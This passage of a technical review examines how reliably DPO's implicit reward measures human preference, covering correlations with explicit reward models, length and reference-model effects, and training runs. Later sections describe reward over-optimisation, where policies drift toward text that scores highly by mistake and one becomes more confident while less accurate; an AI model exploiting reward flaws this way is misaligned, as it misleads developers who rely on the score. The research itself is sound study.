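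Implicit margins from the 1B and 3B models correlated strongly with each other, so random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain the weak correlation between implicit and explicit margins. But both implicit scores come from the same method and model family, so their agreement is weak evidence that either one measures preference.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports correlation coefficients between DPO's margin on each held-out pair and the gap between the two responses' ratings. These ratings came from language models, which had rated every response in UltraFeedback, rather than from a trained reward model.

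| Model | Training pairs | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7,500 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | about 60,000 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 60,000 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 69% |

The correlation more than doubled from the smallest training set to the full one, so Deng and colleagues' result may partly reflect training on only 2,000 pairs. Even with the full dataset, the rating gaps explained only about 9% of the variance in the 3B model's margins. Ordinary labels don't record how strong a preference is, but that explains only part of the weak correlation, because the 3B model's Pearson correlation rose only to 0.34 when Chittepu and colleagues built the rating gaps into DPO's loss.

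These coefficients also depend on how the pairs are arranged. The preferred response always has the higher rating, so the rating gap is never negative. The correlation therefore measures only whether larger gaps go with larger margins, and gives the score no credit for getting the direction right. Randomly swapping the two responses in half the pairs would change a correlation of $r$ to

$$\frac{r + ab}{\sqrt{(1+a^2)(1+b^2)}}$$

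where $a$ and $b$ are the averages of the two original margins, each divided by its standard deviation. An accuracy of 71% implies that $a$ is about 0.55 if the implicit margins follow a normal distribution. If $b$ is 1, a correlation of 0.29 becomes 0.52. Coefficients from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies arranged their pairs in the same way.

### How far explicit scores agree with each other

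A weak correlation with one explicit reward model would be less of a problem for the implicit reward if explicit reward models also correlated weakly with each other. Deng and colleagues plotted the margins of two explicit reward models that performed similarly on RewardBench, using pairs chosen for their large margins under the first model. The second model often showed no clear preference on these pairs. Some of this disagreement is inevitable, because a pair chosen for an extreme value on one noisy score will usually look less extreme on another. Deng and colleagues give no correlation coefficient for this comparison either.

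Published accuracies put limits on agreement. Two scores must disagree on at least as large a share of pairs as the difference between their accuracies. On the RewardBench pairs in which the rejected response answers a similar but different question, the explicit reward models ArmoRM and Starling-RM-34B must have disagreed at least 36.6% of the time. On the same pairs, the implicit reward of Tülu 2 DPO 13B disagreed with Starling at least 40.3% of the time. Agreement depends heavily on which pairs a study uses. On RewardBench's much easier chat pairs, any two of the eight leading explicit models agreed at least 93.8% of the time.

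Chittepu and colleagues also compared an explicit reward model, UltraRM, with GPT-4.1-mini acting as a judge on 512 prompts, and the two agreed 69% of the time. The 3B model's implicit reward matched the order of UltraFeedback's ratings on 71% of pairs, so this much disagreement is not unusual. The comparison favors the implicit reward, though, because its training labels came from ratings of the same kind.

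The implicit reward is a less accurate measure of how strong a preference is. Chittepu and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two preference pairs at a time and asked which reflected the stronger preference. Excluding ties, its answers matched the order of the rating gaps 75.4% of the time. If margins are normally distributed, a Spearman correlation of 0.30 implies that the implicit reward would match that order only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of GPT-4.1's advantage may come from rating responses similarly to its predecessor GPT-4, which labelled UltraFeedback.

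Two reward models can agree about which language model is better and still disagree about individual pairs. Chittepu and colleagues used UltraRM and a newer Skywork reward model to compare five DPO variants with ordinary DPO. The two reward models' win rates for the five variants had a correlation of 0.95. Each win rate averages over many prompts, so disagreements about single responses largely cancel out.

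Researchers could measure pair-by-pair agreement between explicit reward models without training any new models. They could take UltraFeedback's held-out pairs, randomize the order of the responses in each pair, score them with two explicit reward models and two DPO models, and correlate all the margins. If the explicit models correlated at 0.6 with each other but at only 0.3 with the implicit rewards, the implicit rewards would be either noisier or measuring something different, and the correlation between the two DPO models would help show which. If every correlation were near 0.3, the disagreement wouldn't be specific to implicit rewards. Repeating the calculation with the difference in length held constant would show how much of each correlation came from length. A high correlation between the explicit models could still reflect shared errors, as with Gehrmann's two reasoning models,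 which agreed far more often than their accuracy would predict.

### Training on pairs where the scores disagree

Deng and colleagues tested how well each margin selects training pairs by running DPO on Llama 3.2 3B with 2,000 selected pairs per run. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's outputs with reference responses. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Selected pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
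|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Largest explicit margins | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Most negative explicit margins | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Largest implicit margins | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Most negative implicit margins | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| High on both margins | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

A negative margin means the score contradicts the label. Training on the pairs with the most negative margins gave worse results than training on random pairs for both scores and all three datasets, so each score contains some information about which labels are bad. The implicit margin was much better at finding the pairs that hurt training in HH-RLHF, possibly because the implicit reward was trained on pairs from that dataset, which were less familiar to the Skywork model.

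The summaries are the most informative case. Pairs with the largest implicit margins were worse than random pairs, but pairs with large margins on both scores were far better than those chosen by the explicit margin alone. Combining the scores would have added little if their errors were the same. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a 17-point gap is much larger than the sampling error of about 2.5 points on 400 test prompts.

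To combine the scores, Deng and colleagues convert each margin to a probability that the label is right, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and calculate

$$\frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 gets 0.69, while a pair with 0.7 for both gets 0.84. The formula therefore ranks moderate agreement above a confident score that the other score contradicts. It assumes the scores' errors are independent. A weak correlation makes this assumption more plausible but doesn't prove it.

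Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, examined contradictions more directly. In one example, an explicit reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 above the correct one, while the policy favored the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the policy's margin from the reward model's gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so the policy could seemingly learn a lot from the pair. Huang and colleagues instead subtract the absolute values, which gives 0.7 and excludes the pair from the selection.

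Huang and colleagues used each formula to select the top 10% of pairs and asked GPT-4 to judge them again. GPT-4 agreed with the reward model's labels notably more often when absolute values had removed the strong contradictions. This suggests that a strong contradiction can indicate an error by the reward model, though it doesn't mean the policy is usually right. The result also concerns SimPO's score rather than DPO's, because the researchers calculated margins before training, when DPO's implicit reward is still zero for every response.

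*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* recommends nearly the opposite of Deng and colleagues' rule. It keeps the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, counting negative margins as smaller than zero, because it considers these pairs the hardest and most informative. DPO on these pairs gave length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates 0.9 to 1.3 points higher than DPO on random pairs across four datasets. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 18.4%, the same as with the full dataset.

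If the selecting model was right on about 71% of UltraFeedback pairs, like the 3B model in the table of correlations, then 29% of its margins were negative. The lowest 10% would therefore all belong to pairs whose labels it contradicted, and such pairs did a lot of damage in Deng and colleagues' study. The theoretical argument for small margins doesn't resolve this conflict, because it covers only margins of zero or more. DPO gives even more weight to pairs with negative margins, so a mislabelled pair can have more influence than a difficult one. The studies differed in the selecting model, the model they trained and the share of pairs they kept, and any of these could explain the conflict.

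### The size of the margin

In theory, the implicit margin should be near zero when two responses are equally good. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) tested this with Chinese-to-English translations. After DPO on pairs with a clear winner, margins on held-out ties had a standard deviation of about 9, compared with about 12 for clear pairs. A margin of 9 corresponds to a 99.99% chance that people would choose the higher-scoring translation, so the model predicted a near-certain preference for many pairs with no real difference in quality.

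DPO doesn't always produce such large margins. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports an average margin of only 0.54 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, which corresponds to a 63% chance that the chosen response is preferred. A margin of 2 would be ordinary in the translation study but large in this one, so a fixed threshold for selecting data can't be reused from one trained model to another.

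Dividing margins by the spread of a model's scores removes this difference in scale. In the matched experiments of *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, implicit rewards still had smaller margins than explicit ones after this adjustment. Smaller margins are easier to reverse. If rewording adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the margin, it reverses a margin of 0.5 about 16% of the time and a margin of 1 about 2% of the time. Margin size also matters in reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from the differences between the rewards of its own responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that a policy can learn slowly even from an accurate reward model if those differences are small.

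However, if the spread covers responses to many prompts, it includes differences in the zero point between prompts, which have nothing to do with preference. These differences could make an implicit reward's adjusted margins look small even when the reward separates the responses to each prompt well.

A model can also improve at ranking while its margins become less informative. Chittepu and colleagues trained two variants of DPO on comparisons between preference pairs. The first compared every pair with the same number of weaker pairs and reached 80% reward accuracy, but its margins had a Pearson correlation of only 0.24 with the rating gaps. The second compared pairs at random and reached 71% accuracy and a correlation of 0.36. UltraRM preferred the first model's outputs to ordinary DPO's 58% of the time and the second's 62%, so the model with lower reward accuracy wrote better responses.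 The variants also differed in how often they trained on weak preferences, so better margins may not explain the second model's higher win rate.

### Evidence from contrastive decoding

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a "strong linear correlation" between implicit and explicit rewards, in contrast to Deng and colleagues. The study used contrastive decoding, which favours words that DPO made more likely. At each step, it scores the candidate tokens by

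$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \alpha\log\pi$$

and excludes tokens that the policy considers very unlikely. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary decoding, and setting it to 0 uses only the log-ratio. Suppose the policy gives two words probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the reference model gives them 0.6 and 0.1. Ordinary decoding favours the first word. The log-ratios are −0.18 and 1.10, so contrastive decoding favours the second whenever $\alpha$ is below about 0.71.

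Because $\alpha$ directly changes the implicit reward, the experiment can test whether the explicit reward changes with it. In 3B models from the Llama and Qwen families, the implicit reward fell steadily as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, as expected from the formula. The explicit reward stayed fairly high until $\alpha$ reached 0.5, then dropped sharply. In direct comparisons, responses generated with $\alpha$ at or below 0.5 also consistently beat those generated with higher values. Response lengths barely changed, so length is unlikely to explain these differences.

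The strong correlation may come from the choice of responses. Deng and colleagues compared margins within labelled pairs, while this study compared the rewards of individual responses, including some that contrastive decoding had steered towards high implicit rewards. If ordinary responses scored low on both rewards and contrastive ones scored high on both, the overall correlation could be strong even with no correlation within either group. The DPO models had also trained on samples from their own starting models, so the text they scored was more familiar to them than most of UltraFeedback would be. The study gives no coefficient for responses to the same prompt at a single value of $\alpha$, which would be closer to the task of choosing among several candidates. The implicit reward may be a poor guide for that task, because in the flat part of the curve, lowering $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0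 raised the implicit reward further but brought little or no gain in explicit reward.

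## Sensitivity studies: what else moves the score

The weak agreement between implicit and explicit scores on individual pairs could mean that the implicit reward is unreliable, or that it depends on something besides preference. Retraining with a new random seed or computing the score at another checkpoint tests its reliability. To test discriminant validity, researchers can check whether the score tracks response length or the tendencies of the initial model.

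### Length

In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues tested discriminant validity by measuring how closely the score follows length. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on summaries of Reddit posts, sampled summaries of held-out posts from each model, and fitted the regression

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \epsilon$$

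where $|y|$ is the length of the summary. They repeated this for each model size and checkpoint and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variance in the log-ratio that length explains. Length explained much more for the 1B model than for the two larger ones. At every size, it also explained more when training held the policy closer to the reference model. Their hypothesis is that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move, relies on the simplest features that separate preferred from rejected responses, and length is one of the simplest.

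Some dependence on length would arise even without a preference for it, because the log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Suppose each token of a sampled summary adds an independent amount with mean $m$. For a policy close to its reference model, the variance of that amount is about $2m$. If summaries average 40 tokens with a standard deviation of 10, length explains a share of

$$\frac{100m}{100m + 80}$$

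which is 2% when $m$ is 0.02 and 20% when $m$ is 0.2. On this account, the dependence should grow as the policy moves away from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues found the opposite, so the summation can't explain their result.

The regression pools summaries of different posts, and the implicit reward's zero point varies from post to post. If posts that need longer summaries also have higher zero points, length will seem to affect the score more than it does. Comparing several summaries of the same post would avoid this problem. Some of the dependence on length may also be legitimate, if the labellers wanted fuller summaries.

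One correction, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward that the policy maximises. Solving for the original reward then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha |y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The log-ratio term alone now estimates the reward minus the length penalty. With $\alpha = 0.01$, if one answer is 60 tokens longer than another, the term understates people's preference for the longer one by 0.6. A developer may want the penalized score, but anyone using the score to predict human choices should add $\alpha|y|$ back.

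Rafailov and colleagues tried this correction on the 2.8B model. It improved length-adjusted win rates, but it did worse than ordinary DPO when the policy stayed close to the reference model. Quality still declined once the policy had moved far enough from the reference model, so training also over-exploited features other than length.

Length also affects the score through the token that ends a response. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO and found that, among tokens that appeared at least 100 times, this one fell most in probability. The drop was larger, and the outputs generally longer, when $\beta$ was smaller. To illustrate how extreme such changes can be, they note that a fall of 10 in log-probability makes a token about 22,000 times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, that would lower the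 implicit reward by 1. Every finished response contains the end token once, so the effect largely cancels when both responses are complete. A response cut off by a length limit doesn't contain it, so it could outscore a finished answer of the same quality.

### The reference model

In theory, the margins don't depend on $\beta$ or the choice of reference model, so changing either one tests their reliability, much like giving people two versions of the same exam.

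Liu and colleagues trained two models on UltraFeedback, varying $\beta$ by a factor of 20. The table shows reward accuracy and likelihood ranking accuracy on held-out pairs, along with length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all in percent.

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B, reward | Mistral 7B, likelihood | Mistral 7B, win rate | Tülu 2 7B, reward | Tülu 2 7B, likelihood | Tülu 2 7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
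| Before DPO | – | 43.5 | 7.6 | – | 43.9 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 71.8 | 49.5 | 14.0 | 77.3 | 46.2 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 51.3 | 13.3 | 77.8 | 48.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 74.6 | 54.4 | 16.1 | 76.6 | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 60.5 | 16.3 | 75.8 | 60.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 76.6 | 70.4 | 12.4 | 75.0 | 68.0 | degenerate |

Lowering $\beta$ raised likelihood ranking accuracy by more than 20 points but changed reward accuracy by less than 5. This fits the theory, because a margin of 1 requires a shift of 10 nats in the policy's log-probabilities when $\beta$ is 0.1 and 200 nats when it is 0.005. A smaller $\beta$ therefore reverses many more of the reference model's rankings, so the low likelihood accuracy of released models is partly due to their developers' choice of $\beta$. The Tülu model's implicit reward still ranked 75% of pairs correctly at a setting where the model's generated text had degenerated.

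Stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable scores. A stricter test would train models with different values of $\beta$ and correlate their margins on the same pairs.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the reference model with a stronger one. The table gives the best win rate across several values of $\beta$.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Own starting point as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
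|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

A stronger reference model helped only when it was related to the model in training. Tülu 2 7B descends from Llama 2, and it did best with the Llama reference. These figures describe the models' outputs, not their scores, but a change of reference model also changes what the score contains. If $\pi_0$ is the policy's starting point, the implicit reward becomes

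$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first term is the effect of training. The second is a difference between two existing models, and it is zero only when the policy starts as a copy of the reference model. Suppose the two models' log-probability gaps for a pair differ by 20 nats. With $\beta = 1$, the best setting for both successful replacements, the pair has a margin of 20 or −20 before training starts. If it is −20, the pair's loss starts at 20 instead of the usual 0.69. Related models probably differ less, which may be why they worked better together.

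Tülu 2 and Llama 3 also split text into tokens differently. The implicit reward of a whole response still makes sense, because each model assigns the full text a probability, but the scores of individual tokens do not, because the tokens do not match one to one.

Training without a reference model is equivalent to using one that gives every response the same probability, which turns the KL penalty into a bonus for varied output. When Liu and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way, its best win rate was 12.8%, and its answers were 3.6 times as long as before training, compared with 1.8 times for DPO. The probability of the end token also differed less between preferred and rejected responses. Subtracting the reference model during training therefore seems to limit the influence of length, and keeping it at scoring time also improves accuracy.

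### Checkpoints, tokens and random seeds

People's preference for a given text doesn't change while a model trains, so a reliable score should stabilize. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked the token-level implicit reward through one DPO run. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 2,000 UltraFeedback examples and scored 200 examples at 15 evenly spaced checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they ranked tokens by the absolute size of their scores.

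The ranking gradually approached its final order, but only 56% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there late in training. Two random selections would overlap by 20%, so the early scores partly predicted the later ones. Because the ranking ignores signs, a token could change from strongly positive to strongly negative and still count as stable. But every score starts at zero, so some early instability is unavoidable. The result is mainly a reason to distrust token scores from a barely trained model, and is a weaker guide to how reliable they are at the end of training.

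Zhao and colleagues also measured how much each token's score varied over the second half of training. Scores varied more where the reference model's prediction of the next token was less certain, with a rank correlation of 0.86. This measure counts steady rises as well as random fluctuation, so it may overstate the noise. The fluctuations of neighbouring tokens were nearly independent, which suggests that they partly cancel in a sum and that whole-response scores are steadier than token scores, though the study did not test this.

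If some tokens are noisier than others, adding them with equal weight is wasteful. Zhao and colleagues show that, for independent errors, the least noisy way to preserve a given amount of signal is to weight each token in proportion to

$$\frac{|r_t^*|}{\sigma_t^2}$$

where $r_t^*$ is its true reward and $\sigma_t$ is the standard deviation of the error. A token with the same true reward but twice the error gets a quarter of the weight. Their method, Se-DPO, approximates these weights with a small network and updates them during training. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, it raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 40.8% to 50.6%, while weights fixed early in training reached only 41.2%. The gain remained after adjustment for length, but the average score on another benchmark, MT-Bench, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. Zhao and colleagues report an overlap of 33.6% for the weights in a separate run. That figure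 describes the network's output and should not be confused with the 56% for the implicit reward.

Agreement across random seeds would test reliability more directly, but there is little evidence on it. Some of the experiments that matched implicit and explicit reward models used three seeds, but they reported average accuracy and not whether the three models agreed on individual pairs. Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the margins of 1B and 3B models, which is encouraging because two runs of the same model should agree at least as well. However, this correlation doesn't provide the reliability coefficient needed to correct the implicit reward's weak correlations with other measures.

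### Values inherited from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model, so it could inherit preferences that aren't in its training labels. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama with ones built on Google's Gemma. The comparison tests discriminant validity, because the choice of starting model is part of the method and has nothing to do with what people prefer.

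The first experiment tested ten leading explicit reward models on 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the *worst* thing, so it can't be explained by models scoring certain words highly whatever the question. The log-probabilities of the Llama and Gemma language models showed the same difference, even before instruction tuning.

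Christian and colleagues then treated the difference between the two families as an implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_2/\pi_1)$, where the policy $\pi_2$ is a model from one family and the reference $\pi_1$ is a model from the other. With this reward, they scored each token shared by the two families as a one-word answer.

The plain log-ratio worked badly in this search because of tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose a meaningless fragment has a probability of $10^{-12}$ under one model and $10^{-9}$ under the other. Its log-ratio is 6.9, far above that of a real answer whose probability has risen from 0.1 to 0.5, which is 1.6. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

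$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\pi_1 + \pi_2)\,\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

The real answer now scores 0.48 and the fragment almost zero.

To validate the measure, they fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and compared eight ways of scoring the change. The weighted score ranked all ten words at the top, but the plain log-ratio did not. Since the plain log-ratio is the usual implicit reward without the factor $\beta$, this is a reason to restrict any search for the highest-scoring text to plausible answers. The weighted score is better for finding differences in behaviour, but its values are no longer in log-odds of choice.

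With Gemma 2 2B as the reference model and Llama 3.2 3B as the policy, "Freedom" scored highest as an answer to the "greatest thing" question. "Love" came second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model with a Gemma 2 model, and the gap tended to be wider for larger models. These pairings involve only ten models from two families and all use the same question, so they are not 21 independent results.

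Christian and colleagues found that preference training reduced such differences but did not fully remove them. They trained explicit reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on identical data with identical settings. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the two models narrowed during the first third of training and then remained. In tests with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to close most of the gap, and a model based on Qwen2.5 3B still differed from both.

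These log-ratios compare existing models from different families, and none of them is the implicit reward of a DPO policy. Ordinary DPO is partly protected from this problem because the policy and the reference model start out identical, so a bias toward "Freedom" that both share cancels from the score. The bias returns if the reference model comes from another family, through the second term in the formula for a replaced reference model. It also remains in scores without a reference model, such as SimPO's. Even in ordinary DPO, the starting model's internal vectors could influence how training on one response affects another, and subtracting the starting probabilities would not remove that influence.

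### Altered prompts and responses

A typing error in the prompt or a synonym in the response should barely change which answer people prefer, so these edits also test reliability. The matched experiments showed that paraphrasing can reverse an implicit reward's rankings. *Reward Auditor*, by Zang and colleagues, examines this sensitivity more broadly, though it covers only two DPO models, Tülu 2 DPO 13B and SOLAR 10.7B Instruct.

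Neither implicit reward model lost significant confidence in the correct response under any of five changes to the prompt, which included typing errors, irrelevant links and odd spacing. Of the 21 explicit reward models, 13 lost significant confidence under at least one change. Implicit rewards may be more robust, or they may depend less on the prompt, as their near-chance accuracy on RMGAP suggests.

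SOLAR lost confidence when the responses were longer or reformatted, but also when their key words were replaced with synonyms (0.27 standard deviations of the change across pairs) and when they were in another language (0.46). Tülu 2 DPO's lack of significant losses is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because the test detects only a fall in average confidence. Rises don't count against a model, and rises on some pairs can offset falls on others. The test can also miss modest effects, since losses of 0.19 standard deviations for one explicit model were not significant.

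Zang and colleagues' scoring rule may have contributed to the contrast between the two DPO models. When a DPO model's reference model is unavailable, they set the reference probability to 1, which leaves only the policy's log-probability. If they had to do this for SOLAR, its sensitivity to length would be weak evidence about implicit rewards.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

When a score follows length, developers often subtract the length effect. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this can push a policy towards a different bias. They trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model and deducted up to 8 points per 100 tokens. At the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions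 fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether an answer was right. None of this happened in runs without the penalty, and each setting used four random seeds, so the penalty is the likely cause.

A simplified version of their mathematical example shows how this happens. Suppose a reward is 0.5 times length plus quality, with both measured in standard deviations, and $\beta = 1$. In the reference model's responses, length correlates with confidence at −0.4, because longer answers contain more caveats, and with quality at 0.3. Under the usual KL penalty, rewarding length also lowers confidence by $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ and raises quality by $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$. Removing the length term undoes both effects, so the policy becomes more confident and its answers get worse.

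A test on fixed responses would miss this, since the corrected score no longer has a length term and its other terms are unchanged. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same result on fixed responses is compatible with a successful correction, a shift to another bias, or an overcorrection that lowers quality, depending on the reference model. To distinguish these outcomes, a developer has to examine what the trained policy writes and measure several features besides the one the correction targets. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed included all of this evidence.

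The theory also covers direct preference methods, so a length correction in DPO could have the same side effects, but the training experiment used only an explicit reward. Penalizing length also doesn't always shift the features that correlate with it. In a separate analysis of 14,375 responses to people describing personal conflicts, answers that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than others, yet the length penalty caused no significant change in how often the trained model gave in to users.

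Lamparth and colleagues also re-examined a published method for removing length bias from five explicit reward models. The method reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts together. Among responses to the same prompt, however, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this new correlation was stronger than the original one. Pooled data could easily be misleading for an implicit reward too, because differences in zero point between prompts can hide or exaggerate a length effect.

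## Training-run studies: whether the score predicts better outputs

Developers who monitor reward accuracy during training, or use the implicit reward to label new pairs, assume that a better score predicts better text. Training runs can test this assumption because each run produces both a score and a policy whose outputs a judge can compare with other text.

### Quality rises and then falls

In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes with DPO, IPO and the hinge loss SLiC, using seven values of β for each. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of Reddit posts with the summaries in the dataset.

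With all three losses, the win rate of the summaries rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model increased. The 1B model moved furthest from the reference model for a given β, and its win rate began to fall almost immediately, while that of the 6.9B model trained with IPO fell little or not at all. In runs with a small β, quality often peaked after a quarter of the data and then fell, before the model had seen any pair twice.

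RLHF has the same problem. A learned reward is partly right and partly wrong. At first, moving towards high-scoring text mostly selects better responses. The further the policy moves, the more it favours responses that score highly by mistake. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton described this pattern in RLHF with the formula

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

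where $R$ is the true quality and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $\log d = a/b - 1$. If $a$ is three times $b$, for example, the peak is at a KL divergence of about 55. With win rate as the measure of quality, this formula fitted the direct methods with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the good fit says little about the mechanism.

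How far a policy can usefully move should depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit for a simplified setting in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the average gain in true reward is at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

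where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p$ is 1% and there are 100,000 comparisons, the limit stops rising once the KL divergence reaches 7.6. Ten times as much data moves that point to 9.9 and raises the maximum gain by only 14%. The limit applies to any policy that learns from the comparisons, including one trained with DPO, but the experiments that support the scaling law used explicit reward models.

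### Reward accuracy and win rate

Neither reward accuracy nor training loss showed where a run was on the hump-shaped win-rate curve. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no correlation between reward accuracy and win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive correlation, but it came entirely from model size, since larger models ranked pairs better and wrote better summaries. IPO models of the same size showed no discernible relationship between the two.

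The experiment by Liu, Liu and Cohan with five values of β gives a similar result. Mistral 7B had its highest reward accuracy at the β that gave its lowest win rate, and the correlation between reward accuracy and win rate across the five settings was −0.14.

Five points are too few to establish the size of a correlation, and the accuracies span less than 5 percentage points, which would weaken any relationship. Reward accuracy may still identify a run that has learned nothing, but the evidence is against using it to choose among runs that all rank the pairs reasonably well.

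### Likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate

Chen and colleagues, in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found a closer relationship between likelihood ranking accuracy and win rate. They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to training prompts at successive checkpoints. Early in training, the two measures rose together. Once the model's weights had moved far enough from their starting values, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so the usual check for overfitting would not have detected the decline.

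In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference model's log-probability gap in DPO's loss by a factor γ between 0 and 2. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and a smaller value makes it easier for the policy to reverse the reference model's rankings. Ranking accuracy and win rate tended to move together when γ was large. They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages the writing ability a model learned in pretraining.

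These results don't show that implicit reward accuracy predicts win rate, even near the reference model. A policy can have high reward accuracy while still assigning the rejected response a higher probability in most pairs. The early agreement could also arise simply because training improves both at first. Likelihood ranking accuracy also didn't indicate when to stop training, which a useful predictor would need to do.

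### Margins that grow while quality falls

The size of the margin can be just as misleading. Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, used DPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on customer-service tasks that require calling software tools. Each of the 161 preference pairs came from the point where a successful and a failed attempt at the same task diverged. Tang tested 16 combinations of β, learning rate and training length, including these three:

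| Reward of preferred response | Margin | Reward accuracy | Effect on task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 2.83 | 93% | Improved on airline, retail and banking tasks |
| −0.28 | 3.93 | 91% | Banking score collapsed to 0.01 |
| −1.16 | 5.05 | 94% | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

The run with the largest margin and the highest accuracy badly damaged the model. Tang found that the best warning sign was a negative reward for the preferred response, which means training had made correct actions less likely.

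That rule doesn't always hold. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the fall in the preferred response's reward and found another hump, with the best summaries coming from models in which that reward had already fallen somewhat. The source of the preferred responses may explain the difference. Rafailov and colleagues had fine-tuned the reference model on them, which by itself makes their reward likely to fall. Tang's preferred responses were the model's own successful outputs, so they could gain probability at the expense of its failures. Tang's evidence also comes from one model, and the training pairs and the evaluation used the same set of tasks.

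Even when the preferred response's reward is informative, the margin between it and the rejected response's reward can hide that information. *ACPO* (2026) found that DPO in vision-language models first raised the preferred response's reward, then lowered it markedly after about 1,000 steps. The rejected response's reward was also falling, so the two rewards stayed apart.

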